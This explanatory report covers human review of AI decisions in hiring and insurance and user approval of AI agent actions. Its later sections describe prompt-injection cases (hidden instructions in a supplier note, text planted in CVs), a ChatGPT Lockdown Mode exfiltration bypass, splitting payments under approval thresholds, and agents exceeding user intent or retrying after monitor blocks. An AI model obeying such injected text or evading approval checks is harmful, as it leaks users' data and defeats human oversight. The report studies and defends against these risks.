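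Trainees face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who lets a language model list the possible causes of breathlessness and never learns to tell heart problems from lung problems. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for colonoscopy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) extends the concern to psychologists, largely by extrapolating from other fields.

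Loss of skill could eventually make automation bias worse. In Kücking and colleagues' study, people who judged wounds well without AI also made better decisions overall, so a tool that weakens reviewers' unaided judgement may make them worse at correcting it. The colonoscopy figures cover only unaided detection, so they don't show whether the same doctors also became worse at noticing the software's mistakes.

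## Designing and auditing a human review

An employer can decide which errors its reviewers look for, what they see and how long they have for each file, although it can't make them immune to automation bias. It should make these decisions in roughly that order, because the time a file needs depends on what the reviewer has to find in it.

### What the review is for

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a signature on every decision does not show that oversight is effective.

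The framework names three aims, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do, as the hiring manager does after a warning about poor audio. Error detection means noticing a wrong output, perhaps without a warning from the system, and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means correcting bad outputs while leaving good ones alone, ideally so well that the person and the system together outperform either alone.

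An employer that promises synergy between people and AI is promising a lot, because in experiments the two together often did worse than the better one would have done alone. A reliable handover is easier to promise, since it mainly requires a good alarm and someone who is free to respond to it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers, which match the three overseers in their hiring example. The manager works in the real-time layer, the technician in the systemic layer, and the compliance officer in the compliance layer. People in the systemic layer can also redesign or retrain the tool. The layers are roles, so one person can fill more than one, but each kind of error needs someone responsible for it in a layer where it can be seen.

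### Deciding what reviewers look for and what they see

Telling a reviewer to "catch the tool's mistakes" is too vague. A usable list for the hiring tool would include specific errors, such as a transcript that leaves out half an answer or a low score for someone whose accent the software misinterpreted. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, in which the reviewer collects signs of trouble until there are enough to justify stepping in. The employer can therefore write down the cue for each error on its list. For a garbled transcript, the cue is sentences that don't match the recording. Bias against older applicants may leave no cue in any single file, so that error belongs on the technician's list rather than the manager's.

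The employer then has to choose people who can recognise these errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research: an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. A job title is weak evidence that someone has this knowledge. It would be better to give prospective reviewers 30 files with known errors, hide the AI's output and see who finds the errors.

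Reviewers also need easy access to information that the AI did not produce, such as the applicant's video. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, late or scattered across different systems. A manager who needs a separate password to watch the video, for example, will probably read the transcript instead.

If the manager sees the AI's score first, the review is quick, but the score may shape everything the manager notices afterwards. Requiring a provisional judgement before the score appears takes longer, and the evidence that it protects people from wrong advice is mixed. However, it lets the system log the manager's provisional and final judgements, so an auditor can later see how often the score changed the manager's mind and in which direction. An employer that can't do this for every file could do it for a random tenth of them.

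Unlike a score, a warning such as "the audio is poor" can appear from the start, because it shows the manager where to look without suggesting an answer.

Reviewers need both the formal authority to change a result and a practical way to use it. Gaube and colleagues list a reviewer's willingness to act, and the effort and drawbacks of acting, among the factors that determine whether the reviewer will intervene. If accepting a score takes one click and overriding it takes a form and a conversation with the group leader, the employer has made it easier to agree. A bonus for filling vacancies quickly also encourages reviewers to accept the score.

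### How many files people can read

Suppose four reviewers each work six hours a day and 2,000 cases arrive daily. They have about 43 seconds for each case. If a case takes six minutes to read, they can read 240 a day, and the employer would need 34 reviewers to read them all.

The employer might choose 240 of the 2,000 files at random and read those properly. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, there are 100 errors in all the files and about 12 in the sample. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors they read would find about five. Glancing at all 2,000 files would catch more if reviewers spot more than about 5% of errors that way, though it could also lead to many hasty changes.

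Choosing the files well makes more difference. If a warning system can select 240 files that contain half of the 100 errors, the same reviewers would catch about 20. But a warning system finds only errors with known cues, so it makes sense to keep perhaps 40 of the 240 places for randomly chosen files, in case the tool has started to fail in a new way.

None of this gives the other 1,760 people a human decision. Under the UK guidance, the employer would have to treat those decisions as automated and offer the corresponding safeguards.

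When reviewers get too little time, they may try to read everything anyway. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check two sets of 41 test answers graded by an AI, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline answers. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep reviewers motivated, but there is no reason to expect the errors to be in those answers. The workshops examined how people experienced the work, so they are weak evidence about which approach catches the most errors.

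If a reviewer spends an extra minute writing down reasons, the daily total falls from 240 files to 205. This is worthwhile if the note mentions evidence from the file, such as "the recording is clear and she describes managing a team of six, which the transcript omits". Reviewers should also record reasons for agreeing, at least in a sample of cases. Otherwise they can avoid paperwork by agreeing. The technician can then use notes from several managers to find, for example, that one microphone setting is causing most of the trouble. Drop-down menus are faster but less useful, because a reviewer can select "assessment reviewed" without having assessed anything.

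### Whether the review does more good than harm

Suppose the employer finds enough staff to read all 2,000 files. The AI is wrong in 100 cases, and reviewers correct 40% of those errors, leaving 60. They also wrongly change 3% of the 1,900 correct decisions, which adds 57 errors. The review takes 200 hours and raises the total number of errors from 100 to 117.

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more decisions than they wrongly change. If e is the error rate before review, c is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and s is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change, then e × c must be greater than (1 − e) × s. Here reviewers correct 0.05 × 0.4, or 2% of all cases, and wrongly change 0.95 × 0.03, or 2.85%, so review adds errors. It would break even if reviewers caught 57% of the errors, or if they wrongly changed only about 2.1% of the correct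 decisions.

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If an AI error that stays in place costs M and a spoiled decision costs F, the condition becomes

e × c × M > (1 − e) × s × F

With the same rates, the review is worthwhile only if M is more than about 1.4 times F, before counting the reviewers' pay. In hiring, the ratio depends on which way the reviewer changes the decision. Wrongly inviting someone wastes an hour of interviewing, whereas wrongly rejecting someone may deprive them of a job. An employer might therefore let one manager overturn a rejection alone but ask for a second opinion before a manager overturns an invitation.

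Second opinions can help more generally because they are needed only when a reviewer wants to change a result. The reviewers proposed 97 changes, of which 40 were right and 57 were wrong. If a colleague read those files separately and confirmed 80% of the right changes but only 30% of the wrong ones, 32 right changes and about 17 wrong ones would remain.

| Arrangement | AI errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left in 2,000 cases |
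|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 57 | 117 |
| A colleague must confirm each change | 32 | 17 | 85 |

Reading 97 files again adds less than 10 hours to the first 200 hours of review. The rates are assumptions. A colleague who sees the first reviewer's opinion may also just agree with it. The extra step could discourage overrides, so the request for a second opinion should go out automatically, without more work for the first reviewer.

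### Auditing with seeded cases

An employer can't use these formulas until it knows what share of errors its reviewers catch. Its normal records show which decisions the reviewers changed but not which errors they missed, so an auditor has to add seeded cases, whose errors are known in advance.

An auditor can create a clear error even in hiring, where the right answer is rarely known. For instance, they could take an interview that several experienced recruiters rated highly, garble its transcript so that the tool gives it a low score, and put it in a manager's queue. Somebody has to remove the seeded case before it takes a real applicant's place. A hospital also has to keep seeded scans from delaying the reading of real ones.

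If reviewers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 53%. This imprecise estimate can still be useful, because even at a true rate of 53%, reviewers in the example would correct 53 errors but spoil 57 correct decisions. The auditor would need 240 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about 34% to 46%.

An audit that tests reviewers only on AI errors can't measure how often they spoil correct decisions. A reviewer who rejected every AI output would catch all 60 errors and look perfect. The auditor therefore also needs control cases, in which the AI's output is known to be right. If reviewers wrongly change 6 of 200 controls, the estimated rate is 3%, but the confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. That means between 26 and 121 spoiled decisions in 2,000 cases, so 200 controls are too few to tell whether this review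 does more good than harm.

Seeded cases can make a review look better than it is if the planted errors are cruder than real ones, or if reviewers learn to recognise them. A made-up applicant with no online presence is easy to spot, and reviewers may tell each other which cases are planted. Adding many seeds at once may also make reviewers search harder, because they meet errors more often. If an auditor adds 60 seeded errors to one day's 2,000 cases, the share of files with errors rises from 5% to almost 8%. Spreading the seeds over five days keeps the share below 6%. Auditors can also plant only the errors they have thought of. A high detection rate for garbled transcripts is no evidence that managers would notice the tool marking down applicants who speak slowly.

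### Time per case and override rates

Time records are easy to collect and can reveal an impossible workload. A manager who decided in 20 seconds on a file containing a ten-minute video didn't watch all of it.

An average review time can hide approvals made without reading the file. Four reviewers who spend 43 seconds on each of 2,000 cases have the same average as four who read 240 files for six minutes each and approve the rest unread. The auditor should look at the whole distribution and compare each time with what the reviewer opened. Long times are less informative than short ones because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. If the employer sets a minimum time, reviewers will keep files open longer but may not read more of them.

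Override rates are even easier to misread. In the example, reviewers changed 97 of 2,000 decisions, or 4.9%, while the AI was wrong in 5%. Of the 97 changes, 57 were mistakes, and 60 of the AI's errors went uncorrected, yet the review would look almost perfect on a dashboard that showed only the two percentages. A very low override rate is also ambiguous, so the auditor needs seeded cases or a separate rereading to interpret it.

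Comparing override rates between groups of applicants helps, but equal rates aren't necessarily fair. Suppose the tool is wrong about 10% of applicants whose first language is not English and 4% of the others. A manager who overrides 5% of scores in both groups leaves at least half of the errors in the first group uncorrected. The technician needs an estimate of the tool's error rate in each group to know what the override rates should be. Differences between managers are also ambiguous, since one manager may have received harder files or only a few files.

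### Cigna's denials and what appeals reveal

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each request, according to the documents. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes a case.

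The software, called PxDx, was much simpler than the hiring tool. It flagged any test or procedure that wasn't on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

On paper, these reviewers were qualified and had the authority to decide, but they lacked the time and the case files. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared, so it was tracking productivity with data that should have alarmed an auditor.

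Many of these denials made financial sense only if doctors signed them quickly. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list and estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the claims would have been cheaper than reviewing them properly.

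Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and described the system as a way to pay for routine screenings faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna argued in court that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

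The court has not yet decided who is right. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that a federal court in California let a class action go ahead on March 31, 2025. The judge dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their cases. Courthouse News explains that a ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations are plausible. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica for the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds, so it doesn't confirm those figures independently.

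Cigna's appeals also show how hard it is to judge a review by the appeals against its decisions. The company expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials Cigna customers appealed were overturned. If both figures applied to the 300,000 denials, there would have been 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals. The 80% can't be extended to all denials, because the overall error rate could in principle be anything from 4%, if every denial that nobody appealed was right, to 99%, if all of those were wrong.

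People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 80% is likely too high for those who don't. But these bills were typically a few hundred dollars, and many people pay a bill of that size to avoid the trouble. One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna still refused to pay for it. He lost his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, and won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test.

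An insurer could narrow the range by taking a random sample of denials that nobody appealed and having a doctor read each file in full, without seeing the original decision. With 200 files, it could estimate the error rate to within about seven percentage points.

### Employers outside New York City's hiring-audit law

The law required a review in the process involving Cigna's doctors. In New York City, an employer can avoid a duty by giving people a large enough role in its decisions.

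Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers whose managers play the predominant role can properly say they are not covered.

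In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found that 18 had posted an audit report (5%) and 13 had posted a notice to candidates (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly small total of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have sent notices by email, and some may have decided that their managers had the final word. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies, and the paper calls this "null compliance". Two employers could use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures. The counts therefore show how easily an employer could place itself outside the law's scope, but they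 don't show how many employers did so.

Employers' discretion may also skew which audits are published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so selecting 30% of one group and 40% of the other gives 0.75. The tools may in fact select groups at similar rates, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

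Official enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

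The agency would learn more from demonstrations if it also asked for decision logs. An employer that claims its managers give the score little weight should be able to produce cases in which they went against it. If managers followed the score 99% of the time and typically decided in five seconds, the claim would be hard to believe.

### Text written for the screening model

Applicants can also undermine a review by putting text in a CV that is meant for the software and that a recruiter would not notice. Punzi and colleagues describe the usual sequence in AI-assisted screening. Software extracts the text of a CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants, and then a recruiter decides. The extraction step is the weak point because the software may read text that isn't visible on the page. Planted text might list qualifications the applicant doesn't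 have or, if a language model does the scoring, be written to influence the score directly.

Recruiters have a fair chance of noticing that a highly ranked applicant doesn't fit the job if they read the original CV, but almost no chance if they see only a score and a machine-written summary, because both come from the manipulated text.

Even a careful review of the shortlist corrects only some of the errors caused by planted text. Suppose the tool picks 20 of 400 applicants, five of them because of planted text. The recruiter may reject all five, but five honest applicants have already lost their places, and nobody will read their files. Requiring people to review every rejection would help those applicants, but the recruiter would have to find them among 380 rejected files.

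The employer therefore needs a safeguard before the ranking. The provider can compare the text extracted from a CV with what appears on the page and score only the visible part. A mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection, because a template or conversion error can produce hidden text without the applicant knowing. The provider can also design the scoring so that the model treats everything in a CV as material to assess and never as an instruction.

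Seeded cases are a poor test of this safeguard, because applicants can change their methods and tell each other what works. Here the employer needs a red team that submits manipulated applications and changes its methods when the software catches one.

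## Human approval of the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can run commands, send messages or pay bills on a user's behalf. The user often has to judge single steps while the work is still going on, unlike a hiring manager who judges a finished recommendation about one applicant. The agent asks for permission and carries on after the user approves or refuses. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), one session can include hundreds of these requests.

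Most approval requests give the user very little information for judging the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical prompt in commercial products shows a raw command on a single line. A short command may start a long program that the user has never read.

### Harm that no single request reveals

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain and three co-authors describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note, an attack known as prompt injection, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

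Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
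| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The summary's additional benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two interfaces.

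Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 requests a day would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the summary. Few people will spend nearly an hour a day on permission prompts, so a provider that wants users to read them has to send fewer.

### What a 93% approval rate can't show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

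Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, five of them harmful, and two users each approve 93. The first user reads every request and refuses the five harmful ones, plus two harmless ones out of caution. The second refuses seven requests roughly at random, and so stops about one harmful request every three days, despite having the same approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a careful user should approve nearly all requests, and a 93% approval rate would mean many needless refusals.

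The provider could tell the two users apart by planting requests that look dangerous but that the product never carries out. If it planted ten over a month, a user who catches 90% of harmful requests would refuse about nine. A user who refuses 7% of all requests, harmful or not, would have less than a 3% chance of refusing three or more.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

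The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic reviewer. The volunteers in the invoice study did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to be suspicious, and judging requests was their only task.

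There is less independent evidence on fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. People seldom file a report when a prompt prevents an accident, so these counts can't show how often approval works.

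Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Some products let a user turn one approval into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may click "allow" repeatedly because of habit, tiredness or a deadline. A product that learned its user's preferences from those clicks could approve things the user never wanted.

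### Fixed limits on what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can use only approved files and network connections. The agent doesn't need to ask before each step inside it. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. With that reduction, 100 requests a day would become 16, and reading those with the fuller summary would take about nine minutes.

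The main drawback is maintenance. Somebody has to configure every new tool, and a task that requires the internet or the user's other files may not work until they loosen the limits.

Sandboxes typically fail along the routes they leave open. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with network access can leak data that the agent can read. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, and the agent's file tools run outside it. In the invoice example, the user would have to allow messages to the auditor, and the raw rows would leave by that route. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

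### The Lockdown Mode bypass

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode sets fixed limits on ChatGPT for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI announced the optional setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode and some other features. Hidden instructions can still reach the model, but the setting is meant to prevent them from sending the user's data to an attacker.

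ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also takes some decisions away from users. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, users can't approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, so an attacker can't gain access there by persuading them to click "allow". However, users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the setting because its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement, which a clever attack could mislead. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data.

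In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a bypass discovered by the security company Check Point. A malicious web page preview in ChatGPT could open a pop-up window that Lockdown Mode didn't control, and an attacker could then collect the user's messages. In one desktop version of ChatGPT, the attack didn't require a click from the victim. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on September 18 by removing two permissions from the preview, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. Check Point repeated its test, and the technique no longer worked.

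The limits didn't cover the pop-up window, so nobody had to persuade the model to break a rule. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another overlooked route for data to leave ChatGPT. An attacker who finds a gap like this can exploit it every time, and the user gets no prompt that might raise suspicion. But engineers can close a known gap completely, which is rarely possible with a filter bypass. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex.

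### Asking only about serious or irreversible actions

Another way to reduce approval requests is to ask only when an action could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. An agent might draft emails freely but ask before sending one outside the company. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a version of this approach in which users set one standing rule for each category of consequence before the agent starts work.

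Requiring approval only for certain actions means sorting actions in advance, including some that nobody has thought of yet. This approach typically fails when harmful actions stay below the approval threshold. If an agent must ask before any payment over $100, it can make ten payments of $90 without asking. With an additional limit of $200 a day, the third payment would trigger a request. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment to avoid approval always worked when there was no limit on the total and never worked when there was one.

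The same simulations suggest that sending fewer approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones are important. This seems right, but the rate at which people tire was assumed rather than measured.

A product can also ask the user to approve a plan rather than each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, although many rejections may mean that the user wants a different approach, not that the plan is dangerous. Approving a plan doesn't protect against what happens later. For example, "Send the auditor the totals" would have been a good plan before the agent read the supplier's note.

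### An automatic reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A classifier checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor a hidden instruction can easily influence its decision. In the invoice example, the classifier would receive both the "totals only" instruction and the commands the agent used to build the report, so it might detect the conflict.

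The classifier is a cascade, like the filters that check chatbot traffic. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second reduced the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%. But the complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had approved. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

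Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands in the seeded test, far more than the paid testers did. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of manually approved ones. This second comparison is weaker because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two modes for different work.

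When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product asks the user to decide. The limit is necessary because an agent may keep pursuing the same harmful result. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. An agent that stopped pursuing the harmful result after the first block would be much less dangerous.

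Hossain and colleagues built a monitor specifically for harmful sequences of actions. It records which files the agent used to make other files and distinguishes violations from cases with too little evidence to judge. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked both violations and unclear cases, the share of runs with one agent that ended in unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A product could instead refer the unclear cases to the user, if there aren't too many.

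An automatic reviewer uses some computing time, and users may stop paying attention because it is usually right. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who already reads every request carefully.

### Reviewing afterwards and undoing

A user who can reverse an action doesn't have to approve it first. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files freely because programmers normally use version control, software that stores earlier versions of their files. The user can review all the changes at once when the task is finished, which makes it easier to see how the steps fit together.

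The provider has to store those earlier versions, and someone has to do the reviewing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but interrupt the agent more often too. Some of them may now watch the agent work instead of reading every request, which is reasonable as long as they are at the screen.

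Users can't undo an action once its effect has left their control. For example, they can't take back invoice rows that the auditor has already read. Version control also can't restore work that the user never saved to it, so Anthropic's reviewer checks for unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them. Providers can make other actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or holding outgoing email for ten minutes, but the email delay helps only if the user checks the outbox in time.
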